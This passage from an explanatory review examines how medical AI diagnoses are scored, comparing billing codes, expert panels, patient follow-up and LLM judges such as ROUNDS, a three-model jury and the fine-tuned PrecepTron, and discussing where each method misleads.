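These calculations assume that the errors are independent, and in medicine they often aren't. A model that learned from doctors' notes may repeat doctors' mistakes. If it matched a 90% accurate reference in every case, including the errors, it would score 100% and rank above the perfect system, which would still score 90%.

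### Billing codes as the answer key

Discharge codes are attractive for AI evaluations because hospitals already have millions of them. In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) tested 21 language models on 1,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They treated each patient's diagnostic codes, 14.4 on average, as the true diagnoses.

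The models received only part of each patient's record, without medical histories, physical examinations or electrocardiograms. A model can't be expected to recognise some heart rhythm disorders without an electrocardiogram. Some codes, such as the one for homelessness, were not diagnoses. A judge model compared each model's diagnoses with the codes, and Sarvari and Al-fagih therefore had it set aside any code that was not a diagnosis or that nobody could have inferred from the data.

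Gemini 2.5 got the best result with GPT-4.1 as the judge, a hit rate of 97.4%. It found 5,767 of the 5,921 diagnosis codes that the judge kept. The judge had excluded the other 8,482 of the 14,403 codes, so the published score covers only 41% of the total.

Many of these exclusions were probably fair, but the number excluded depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4 Turbo counted 7,246 codes when judging GPT-4.1's diagnoses, for a hit rate of 99.8%, while GPT-4.1 counted only 5,575 when judging its own, for a hit rate of 96.8%.

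The journal's reviewers warned that the billing reports used as ground truth might present an incomplete diagnosis as the final one, which would distort the models' measured accuracy. They also asked for a discussion of the problems with using these reports as ground truth. In their *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models”* (2025), Sarvari and Al-fagih replied that they had added the risk of incomplete diagnoses as a limitation and greatly expanded the limitations section.

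That section mentions the missing patient information and the lack of any human check on the judge, but not the possibility that the codes are wrong. Elsewhere in the article, Sarvari and Al-fagih concede that not every condition appears on the bill, so they didn't count extra diagnoses as errors. This is fair to a model that notices something the hospital never billed for, but a model could also list many diseases the patient didn't have without lowering its score.

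The reviewers' objection still stands because the 97.4% figure measures how often the model named a billed condition that the judge considered visible in the data, not how often the model would be right about a new patient.

### Scoring a system against several experts

Another approach is to test whether a system disagrees with doctors more than the doctors disagree with one another, rather than compare it with a single true answer. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such metrics, RPAD and RRAD. In the study, seven resident physicians read 360 medical conversations and gave three possible diagnoses for each, as did several language models.

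RRAD, the simpler metric, starts with pairs. For any two participants, R is the share of conversations in which their lists have at least one diagnosis in common. The metric compares R between the model and each expert (R_AE) with R between pairs of experts (R_EE):

```text
        (1 − H) × highest R_AE + H × average R_AE
RRAD =  -----------------------------------------
        (1 − H) × lowest R_EE  + H × average R_EE
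```

RPAD has the same form but counts how many of the possible pairs of diagnoses match, so it also penalises a list with one good suggestion and two poor ones. The researchers set H, the "hardness", to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose three doctors' lists overlap in 70%, 60% and 50% of cases, depending on the pair, and a model's lists overlap with theirs in 65%, 60% and 55% of cases. At H = 1, the score is the ratio of the two averages, 60/60 = 1, so on average the model agrees with the doctors as much as they agree with one another. At H = 0, the score is the model's highest overlap with any doctor divided by the lowest overlap between two doctors, or 65/50 = 1.3.

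Replacing one of the doctors with a careless colleague can raise the lenient version of the score without any change in the model. If the colleague agreed with each of the other two doctors in only 20% of cases, the score could rise to 65/20 = 3.25. The strict version is less sensitive to one bad expert, though it can also rise this way.

Kopanichuk and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, with no meaningful lead over GPT-4o or GigaChat-Max. Two other models scored below 1 on recall even in the lenient version. Kopanichuk and colleagues conclude that the best models are at least as consistent with the experts as the experts are with one another.

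Comparing a model with seven physicians is fairer than comparing it with one, and it suits conditions that no test can confirm. But like kappa, the metrics measure only agreement, so a model loses points if it spots a disease that all seven physicians missed. In half of the conversations, an expert played a patient with a disease fixed in advance, which provided an independent answer that the metrics don't use.

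### Following patients after the visit

Korom and colleagues collected both expert ratings and patient outcomes in their study of AI Consult, a tool used in Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. The tool uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice when it suspects a problem. Penda randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study compared 20,589 visits with the tool to 18,990 without it.

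A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits in that group had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% in the other group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

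Both measures have serious weaknesses. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed poorly on whether the diagnosis contained an error (kappa 0.23). The physicians also worked from notes that the tool had helped shape. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Clinicians may have asked better questions because of the tool, or just written down more of what they already knew. Either would make the diagnosis look better supported in the notes.

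Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call, and patients can feel better without having received good care. Patients who received medicines that raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

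A later randomised trial of the same tool had much better follow-up, losing only about 1% of patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in called on days 3 and 14. For each reported problem, two of six Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the group, decided whether it was a treatment failure. Treatment failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

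Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and again favoured the tool. The odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. But treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

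The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's announcement (26 June 2026), *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is therefore accurate only if "improved" means that experts rated the decisions more highly. The trial also doesn't show that the better ratings were wrong. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

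The Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues had a physician examine the same patients as the community health workers, which gave it a reference that neither Kenyan study had. The health workers first wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from a language model. The physician saw the patient separately and later compared the two plans without being told which was which. For 59 of the patients, academic physicians who had never met them also graded both plans from the written notes.

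On those 59 patients, the academics found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. The physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 93% of the original plans and an improvement of under 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Laboratory tests didn't support the academics' finding of improvement either, since the feedback produced no significant increase in the number of infections and anemia cases detected. However, Abaluck and colleagues had chosen these patients because the physicians considered the original plan harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans, so they were not a random sample.

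Much of the disagreement seems to have come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics expected more benefit than the on-site physicians did from the extra treatment the language model recommended. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about long-term risks, or that the physicians may have known better what would work for the patient in front of them. Deciding between these explanations would take years of follow-up, because the strokes and heart attacks that treatment might prevent usually come long after the visit.

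## How well do judges match a diagnosis to a known answer?

Once researchers accept a reference diagnosis, the judge only has to decide whether a system's proposed diagnosis names the same disease. The judge doesn't have to diagnose the patient, but it must recognize different names for the same disease and distinguish between closely related diseases.

### One reference answer, three replies

Suppose a woman's hair has been thinning for years, and the reference diagnosis is androgenetic alopecia, the common hereditary form of hair loss. Three systems reply "female pattern hair loss", "alopecia" and "telogen effluvium". Female pattern hair loss is another name for the same condition. "Alopecia" is the medical word for hair loss, so the answer is true but adds nothing to what the patient already knows. Telogen effluvium also thins the hair, but it is a temporary shedding that often follows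 illness or childbirth.

The scoring procedure in *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can be applied to these replies. The researchers gave seven language models 1,035 cases, mostly from medical exams, and asked for a diagnosis without showing the answer options. To score a reply, a program first compares its wording with each option and accepts one that scores at least 80 out of 100 for similarity and at least 5 points more than the next. If no option qualifies, GPT-5-mini picks the option that names the same condition as the reply, or none. This judge is given the question and the options, but not the answer key or the full case.

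Say the options are androgenetic alopecia, alopecia areata (patchy hair loss caused by the immune system), telogen effluvium and ringworm of the scalp:

| Reply | Comparison of wording | Rule for the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female pattern hair loss | No option is similar enough | Synonyms count as the same condition | Correct |
| Alopecia | Two options fit equally well | Choose none if it is impossible to decide | Wrong |
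| Telogen effluvium | Matches the third option exactly | Not needed | Wrong |

The result for "alopecia" depends on the other options on the list. The program gives a full score to a word that appears inside a longer name, so if alopecia areata were not an option, it would match "alopecia" to androgenetic alopecia without calling the judge.

Under Fang and colleagues' rules, the judge must also ignore differences in stage or severity and treat a complication as a different disease. Nori and colleagues' judge instead accepted a diagnosis if treatment would stay largely the same. "Alopecia" fails that standard whatever the other options are, because different kinds of hair loss need different treatment. But it could accept the wrong virus as the cause of a cold, because the treatment wouldn't change. Neither rule is obviously better, and a score can depend on which one the researchers chose.

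### Comparing with a record

Matching is easiest when the reference is short and concrete, such as a laboratory result. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiagGym, a model that generates plausible test results so that a diagnostic agent can practise ordering tests. GPT-4o graded DiagGym and four general or medical models on this task. It scored each generated result from 0 to 5 for similarity to the patient's real result, and judged consistency by looking for contradictions within the whole set of generated results.

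For DiagGym and three of the other models, three physicians also graded a random sample of 100 instances by the same rules. The table shows their average similarity score and the share of cases that at least two of them found consistent:

| Source of the results | Similarity, GPT-4o | Similarity, physicians | Consistent, GPT-4o | Consistent, physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiagGym | 3.57 | 4.49 | 97% | 95% |
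| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.58 | 4.09 | 89% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.50 | 3.97 | 92% | 44% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.44 | 3.89 | 90% | 74% |

GPT-4o was much more useful for comparing diagnoses with a real result than for judging consistency. When it had a real result, it ranked these four models in the same order as the physicians, although its scores were 0.9 to 1.5 points lower. When it judged consistency, it approved about 89% or more of each model's cases and ranked Qwen2.5-72B second, while the physicians ranked it last. The samples differ because GPT-4o graded all 863 cases, but this alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 50 percentage points.

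### Why a good kappa can hide false matches

A diagnosis can be worded in more ways than a test result. Two resident physicians independently reviewed 70 of the ROUNDS judge's decisions without knowing what it had decided. The judge had accepted half of the diagnoses as correct and rejected the other half. Excluding the few "not sure" ratings, the physicians agreed with the judge 80.7% of the time (kappa 0.72). They agreed with each other on 84.6% of the diagnoses (kappa 0.75), so the judge looks nearly as good as a third physician.

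However, physicians disagreed with the judge mostly about the matches it accepted. They confirmed the match in only 46 of 67 ratings of accepted diagnoses (68.7%), and found a match the judge had missed in one of 68 ratings of rejected diagnoses. The judge's rejections are therefore almost certainly right, but nearly a third of its acceptances are doubtful. Most of the doubtful ones named a related condition or a more specific form of the reference disease. Whether the more specific answers are errors is debatable, since the exact subtype may be a better diagnosis than the reference.

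These errors could substantially affect the study's results. Comparing wording alone gave the seven models an average accuracy of 35%. Adding the judge's matches raised the average to 57%, so 22 points depend on the judge. If the physicians would confirm only 68.7% of those added matches, about seven of the 22 points are false, and the true average is closer to 50%. This estimate is rough because it applies one small sample to all seven models.

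The correction would strengthen Fang and colleagues' main comparison. The same models averaged 76.9% when they could see the answer options, and did much worse when they had to produce a diagnosis themselves. A judge that is too generous makes that drop look smaller than it is.

### A jury of models on hospital cases

Diagnoses of hospital patients are harder to grade than diagnoses of exam cases because the patients often have several diseases at once, and specialists may disagree about which matters most. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) tested a jury of three models on 300 patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg. For each patient, a panel of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis and wrote down their reasoning. The panels then gave a score from 1 to 5 to a language model's diagnosis of every patient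 and to the ward doctors' diagnosis of 30 of them.

The jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Each model scored the same diagnoses, using the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the reference, and the jury's score was the simple average of the three. A second set of human panels rescored 30 of the language models' diagnoses. Like the jury, these panels had no information about the patient beyond the reference and the diagnosis to be scored.

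The rank correlations below measure how closely each evaluator put the diagnoses in the same order as the first panels. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The last two columns give the average number of points by which each evaluator scored below the first panels:

| What they scored | Correlation, jury | Correlation, second panels | Shortfall, jury | Shortfall, second panels |
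|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 1.30 | 0.37 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

The jury's ranking agreed with the first panels' more closely than the second panels of specialists did, but the jury scored much more strictly. Its lead on diagnosis is less certain than the table suggests. The second panels' correlation is based on only 30 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.67. On those same cases, the jury's lead shrinks from 0.28 to 0.12. The evidence is stronger for clinical reasoning, where the jury led by 0.40 on the shared cases.

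Strictness is fairly easy to correct if it is consistent. Rouillard and colleagues used isotonic regression, which learns from scored examples how to convert jury scores to the panels' scale without ever giving a higher jury score a lower corrected score. If the panels gave an average of 3 to diagnoses that a jury model scored 2, the method turns a 2 into a 3.

On cases not used to fit it, the correction eliminated the average shortfall. The typical error on diagnosis (the root mean squared error) fell from 1.4 points to 1.0. The correction hardly changed the order of the diagnoses, because it only stretches or squeezes the scale. A corrected jury can therefore be right about a system's average score but still be about a point off on a typical patient.

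That is good enough for ranking systems. Even before correction, the jury ranked eight diagnosing systems in nearly the same order as the panels did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.78 (1 means an identical order). Correction raised it to 0.82.

Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe-risk errors, in which the first panels considered a diagnosis dangerous and another evaluator scored its safety at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, compared with 16.7% for the second panels. This comparison is weak evidence because the second panels' rate comes from at most two patients. The jury's rate also comes from its uncorrected scores, and an evaluator that gives low scores to everything will rarely call a dangerous diagnosis safe. Raising the jury's scores to match the panels' could lead to more of these errors.

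Using three models gave little protection against these errors. At least one jury model made a severe-risk error on eight diagnoses, and a majority did on five of those. In one case, the specialists considered a diagnosis dangerous because the patient was young and doctors treat strokes differently in younger people. None of the three models had the patient's age, and a fourth wouldn't have had it either.

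### The same judge can be harsh and lenient

The Johannesburg jury was strict on all four scores, but results in the wider literature are too mixed to conclude that language models are generally stricter than doctors. Li and colleagues' scoping review covered 134 healthcare studies, 19 of which used judges for diagnosis or screening. Researchers who compared judges with people often found moderate to strong agreement, but it varied substantially by task. Of the 134 studies, 132 instructed their judges through prompts. Only 18 combined several judgments into one, 10 fine-tuned a judge on examples, and 8 calibrated it, for instance by swapping the order of two answers.

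Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, provide the most detailed evidence on why agreement varies. They assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores by 11 physicians, mostly from seven published studies. The physicians had graded answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Five tasks serve to test judges:

- **Journal cases.** Lists of possible diagnoses for difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), scored from 0 to 5.
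- **Emergency cases.** Diagnoses for real emergency patients at a Boston hospital, scored on the same scale.
- **Diagnostic reasoning.** Structured answers to six cases, scored out of 19. The rubric gives points for evidence for and against each candidate, for the final diagnosis and for suitable next steps.
- **Management.** Decisions about what to do for the patients in five cases.
- **Consultation notes.** The summary and reasoning in a written note, scored out of 10.

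The next table shows how often each judge agreed with the physicians' final or average score (in %). PrecepTron is Buckley and colleagues' own judge, which they made from the open model Qwen3-32B. The last column shows how often two physicians agreed with each other:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | 74 | 83 | 87 | 82 | 92 | 92 |
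| Emergency cases | 91 | 86 | 87 | 87 | 91 | 88 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 28 | 68 | 30 | 46 | 61 | 67 |
| Management | 84 | 80 | 71 | 72 | 80 | 95 |
| Consultation notes | 82 | 78 | 75 | 76 | 81 | 77 |

These percentages are hard to compare between rows because "agreement" has two meanings. On the journal and emergency cases, a judge agrees if its score is within one point of the physicians' score on the five-point scale. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would agree whenever the physicians gave a 3, 4 or 5, and their average on the journal cases was 4.4. On the other tasks, the two scores must be within 10% of the maximum score of each other, which is less than two points out of 19 on diagnostic reasoning.

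The stricter test explains much of the poor result for Claude and GPT-5 on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians gave these answers 74% of the available points on average, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A judge scoring this much lower could rank the answers sensibly and still miss the 10% margin most of the time. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.54 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for Claude, so their grades were still useful.

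The judges were not stricter than physicians on every task. On the journal cases, Claude gave an average of 71% of the points, while physicians gave 88%. On the emergency cases, which use the same scale, Claude gave 82% and physicians gave 78%. A correction that raised Claude's scores to fit the journal cases would therefore move its emergency scores further from the physicians' scores. Even if Rouillard and colleagues' method works well in one hospital, it may need new physician scores for a different kind of case.

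The judges did not seem to favour answers from their own models, a common worry about automated grading. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference on four tasks. In Johannesburg, the score a jury model gave differed by at most 0.04 points on average when it shared a developer with the diagnosing model.

### Teaching a judge one panel's standards

Buckley and colleagues made PrecepTron by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B separately for each rubric. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained on 2 to 46 cases per task. For diagnostic reasoning, they used 93 scored answers to two cases.

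Most of the answers had high scores, so a model could have learned to give high scores to everything. Buckley and colleagues therefore repeated the low- and middle-scoring examples during training until the groups were closer in size. Without this step, accuracy on consultation notes stayed about the same, but weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

Fine-tuning raised agreement on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable and lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. An automatic method for improving the prompt also lowered agreement on some tasks. A panel's standards seem hard to describe in instructions, even when a model can learn them from examples.

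PrecepTron's claim to physician-level agreement needs some qualification, though. The comparison favours the judge, because it is compared with the physicians' agreed or average score, while each physician is compared with another individual, whose score is noisier. On diagnostic reasoning, PrecepTron's 61% agreement is close to the physicians' 67%, but its weighted kappa is 0.80 and theirs is 0.92. On the emergency cases, fine-tuning raised agreement but lowered weighted kappa from 0.68 to 0.60, compared with 0.77 for Claude.

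Some tasks also have few cases. After setting two cases aside for training, Buckley and colleagues had four left to test diagnostic reasoning and three to test management, with many answers to each. The results are better evidence of how well a judge scores new answers to these cases than of how well it would score answers about new patients.

They then used PrecepTron to regrade the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it was trained on. Its scores reproduced the main findings of all five. For example, Kanjee and colleagues had found in 2023 that GPT-4 did well on the journal's difficult cases, and PrecepTron's scores led to the same conclusion. They also reproduced the 2026 findings by Brodeur and colleagues that diagnoses of emergency patients became more accurate between triage and admission, and that OpenAI's o1 did about as well as the physicians throughout.

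This lets researchers grade a new model by nearly the same standard as the models in those studies, without bringing back the physicians. But it doesn't independently confirm that the studies were right, because PrecepTron learned from their physicians' scores. If a panel was too generous to fluent answers, PrecepTron would probably repeat the mistake. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it reproduces each study's standard without reassessing the clinical questions.

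### Does the rubric reward guessing?

Buckley and colleagues used the automated judge PrecepTron to grade every reply in an experiment that would have taken physicians far too long. They gave GPT-5 the opening of a case, asked for its diagnoses, and repeated this with a little more text each time. The cases included 50 published in NEJM since 2025, after the model's training data ended, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers.

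With 50 tokens or fewer, which is about 40 words, GPT-5 already earned full credit on many cases. A typical case presentation has about 1,600 tokens. The share of cases it solved depends on how long a list the rubric accepts:

| The correct diagnosis must be | Share of cases solved from 50 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| First on the list | 12% |
| Among the first three | 14% |
| Among the first ten | 42% |

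Two-thirds of the credit in the last row therefore comes from diagnoses in fourth to tenth place. The rubric has no penalty for wrong entries, so a list's average credit is the sum of its entries' probabilities of being correct. Ten diagnoses that each have a 4% chance of being correct would get credit in 40% of cases.

Some of these early answers are still impressive. Given only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", GPT-5 ranked anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis first, which was correct. In this disease, which often affects young women, the immune system attacks receptors in the brain. The model can't have diagnosed this patient, because the text hadn't yet mentioned any symptoms. It had her age and sex, and probably drew on patterns in the cases that medical journals publish. A doctor who made the same guess about a young woman admitted to a hospital would nearly always be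 wrong, because most such patients have something far more common.

Other scores are harder to defend. In one case, the correct diagnosis for a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue was an abnormal passage between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, which had formed after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. GPT-5 listed an overactive thyroid with atrial fibrillation, ordinary atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, and PrecepTron gave this list the top score. The reference diagnosis mentions atrial fibrillation only as the condition doctors had already treated. Buckley and colleagues call the decision borderline and suggest that the judge may have learned leniency from the physicians. Fang and colleagues count a complication as a different disease, so under their rule the match is false.

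The longer rubric for diagnostic reasoning has a different weakness. It awards points for discussing each possibility well, so a sensible discussion of the wrong diseases can score highly. GPT-5 reached at least 80% of the maximum on all four test cases within 50 tokens, but in three of them the correct diagnosis was not among the three possibilities it listed. One patient had pernicious anemia, for instance, and GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression.

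No physician graded these short-text answers, so there is some doubt about how much of the effect comes from the rubric and how much from the judge. PrecepTron was trained on answers to the original tasks, and it may score answers too high when a model wrote them after reading only two sentences. The examples of correct guesses suggest that judge error isn't the whole explanation, but a physician's review of just the 21 journal cases solved from so little text would resolve much of the doubt.

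A long list of possible diagnoses can be useful early in a patient's care, when a doctor wants to avoid overlooking something, but it becomes a problem when researchers treat a place on that list as a diagnosis. To address this, they can report the score for the first diagnosis as well as the score for the first ten. They can also measure how much the rest of the case adds to the opening. If a system matched the reference on 80% of cases with the full text and 42% with only the opening, then only the 38-point gain would be evidence that it used the patient's history and test results. Buckley and colleagues similarly recommend releasing information in stages and giving credit for changing a diagnosis when the evidence calls for it.

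### When the judge and the reference disagree

A judge can also fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what the model learned in training. In the hair-loss case, suppose a researcher changes the reference to telogen effluvium. The judge should now pass a system that replies "telogen effluvium" and fail one that replies "female pattern hair loss." But if the judge has also read that the patient's hair thinned gradually over years, it may keep accepting "female pattern hair loss" because that fits the patient better. It would then be making its own diagnosis instead of comparing the reply with the reference, and a score on cases where the reference is right would not reveal this.

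Telling the judge to follow the reference may not be enough. Crupi and colleagues' code judges rejected correct functions for being inefficient, although their instructions asked only about correctness. Swapping in a wrong reference on a few cases is an easy test, because a judge that follows the reference should reverse its verdicts. Fang and colleagues' design reduces the risk by withholding the answer key and most of the case, so the judge has little on which to base its own view.

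A judge that follows the reference faithfully repeats its errors, and expert panels do make mistakes. One panel in Johannesburg gave a diagnosis a low safety score for omitting tuberculosis, which was on the list. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) sent 20 cases in which the models and the panels disagreed most to more senior specialists, whose decisions tended to favour the models.

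Disagreement with a reference can therefore be a reason to check the reference. Rouillard and colleagues first had the jury score the models' diagnoses as if the ward doctors' diagnoses were correct. The lower the models scored for safety, the more likely the specialist panels were to reject the ward doctors' diagnosis on later review. The scores helped the specialists decide which patients' records to reopen, but couldn't show whether the ward doctors or the models had made the mistake.

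Agreement prompts no such review, even though it can be just as misleading. If the ward doctors and a model both miss tuberculosis, their diagnoses match and a perfect matcher will accept the result. It will also accept a lucky guess based on the first line of a case. To find either problem, someone has to check whether the patient's history and test results support the diagnosis.

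## What can a judge check when no confirmed diagnosis exists?

Most consultations end without a biopsy, a published answer or an expert panel's conclusion. A judge then has only the conversation, any patient records, and whatever sources it can look up. It can still check many of the claims made in the consultation besides the diagnosis.

### One consultation, six claims

Suppose a 34-year-old woman tells a medical chatbot that she has had bad headaches for three months. They last about a day, come with nausea and get worse when she climbs stairs. The chatbot replies that this is probably migraine, which no test can confirm. It suggests 400 mg of ibuprofen up to three times a day, cites a guideline against unnecessary brain scans, and says she can wait a month before seeing a doctor.

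| Claim | What a judge can compare it with | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Her headaches come with nausea | The conversation | Whether she described them accurately |
| The dose is within the over-the-counter label | The label | Whether she has a condition, such as a stomach ulcer, that makes ibuprofen risky |
| The guideline advises against scanning people with migraine just to reassure them | The guideline | Whether she has migraine |
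| Migraine explains her headaches | Published diagnostic criteria, in part | Whether something else explains them better |
| The reply leaves out nothing important | Nothing, unless someone has listed what matters | Which omissions matter for her |
| She can safely wait a month | General statistics at best | What will happen to her |

A judge can check part of the fourth claim by comparing what the patient said with the international criteria for migraine, which specify the number of attacks, how long they last and their typical features. But the last criterion is that no other headache disorder accounts for the attacks better, and no document can settle that for this patient.

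Suppose she already takes painkillers on most days, which can itself cause headaches, and the chatbot never asked. The first three claims are still accurate, but more ibuprofen could make her worse. A judge that scored the reply only on the claims it could look up would give it full marks.

### Looking things up and playing roles

A judge with a search tool can check the label and the guideline, and even a judge without one can compare the reply with the patient's record. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to grade second opinions that language models wrote on published hospital cases. An opinion gets 0 out of 3 for factual accuracy if it includes an important made-up fact, such as a test result that isn't in the case. A diagnosis or treatment plan that depends on the made-up fact can score at most 1, however well argued it is.

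GEMA-Score divides the grading of AI-written radiology reports among several agents. They extract each finding, with its location, severity and degree of certainty, and compare it with the radiologist's report. Another agent scores qualities such as readability. The scores were validated by measuring how well they correlated with experts' assessments. The method works only if a radiologist has already written a report.

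MAJ-EVAL uses research papers to identify the groups of people who care about a task and what they value, then assigns an agent to represent each group and has the agents debate. The MAJ-EVAL paper compares the resulting scores with human ratings of summaries of medical studies and of questions about children's stories. These comparisons measure agreement with people, and neither task involved diagnosing a patient.

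Roles may prompt a judge to consider side effects or the patient's point of view, but like any debate between models, they add no new facts about the patient. Bokov and colleagues caution that their simulated specialists are not validated experts and may make the same errors as each other.

### Could a judge that recognises the right diagnosis have made it?

There is a general argument against expecting much from a judge that has no reference diagnosis. To grade a diagnosis correctly, the judge must tell right diagnoses from wrong ones for that patient. If it can do that reliably, it could also diagnose the patient itself by going through a list of possible diseases and stopping at the one it accepts. We therefore have no reason to trust a grade from a judge that couldn't have made the diagnosis. This is a problem mainly in the hardest cases, where people most want a second check.

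Checking an answer can be easier than producing it, so a judge may be useful without being good enough to diagnose. Suppose a patient has one of 20 plausible diseases, and a judge accepts the right one 90% of the time and rejects each wrong one 90% of the time. If it checked all 20, it would accept 1.9 wrong diseases on average, and usually the right one too. It could therefore only narrow the list to about three, but it would still catch nine out of ten wrong diagnoses it was given to check.

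A judge can check a proposed diagnosis most easily when it predicts a specific finding that other diagnoses don't. For example, a judge might not think of hand sanitizer as the cause of a hospital patient's confusion. Once someone proposes it, the judge can look up how the body breaks down isopropyl alcohol, learn that this produces acetone, and check the laboratory report for it. Similarly, comparing a patient with the description of one rare disease is much easier than searching through thousands. Ruling out a diagnosis can be easier still if a single result contradicts it.

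The reply works poorly when several diseases predict the same findings. To accept migraine, the judge has to list the other possible causes of these headaches, as a doctor would, so checking the diagnosis includes most of the work of making it.

### Grading questions that the judge gets wrong

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered every question, and three experts graded each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers left out the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

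Five of the models then served as judges. Because each had also answered the questions itself, the researchers could separate those it had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judges and the experts when the judges graded one answer at a time:

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly, no reference | Judge had answered correctly, expert reference | Judge had answered wrongly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, expert reference |
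|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed poorly with the experts on the questions it had itself answered wrong. Kappa can be low when nearly all the answers to a hard question are wrong, but that can't be the main reason here, because the same judges agreed well with the experts on the same questions once they had a reference.

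Asking the judge to write its own reference didn't reliably help. When GPT-4o chose the correct answer from a pair on questions it had previously got wrong, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

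These results largely support the circularity argument. Llama's kappa was 0.39 on pairs of answers to questions it had got wrong, so it could sometimes recognise a right answer it hadn't produced. The judges are also old, and finance questions have clear answers that experts can write down. A newer model will answer more questions correctly and should judge those questions better, but the study gives no reason to expect accurate grades on the ones it still gets wrong.

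Without a confirmed diagnosis to check against, a judge is probably more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis than to reject a correct one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala which found that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

Krumdick and colleagues also found a way to get references with less work from experts. When experts checked answers that GPT-4o had written and kept the correct ones, these worked nearly as well as references the experts had written themselves (kappa 0.61, compared with 0.69). But when a patient has no confirmed diagnosis, an expert who approves a reference is giving an opinion.

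### Medical reasoning without a reference

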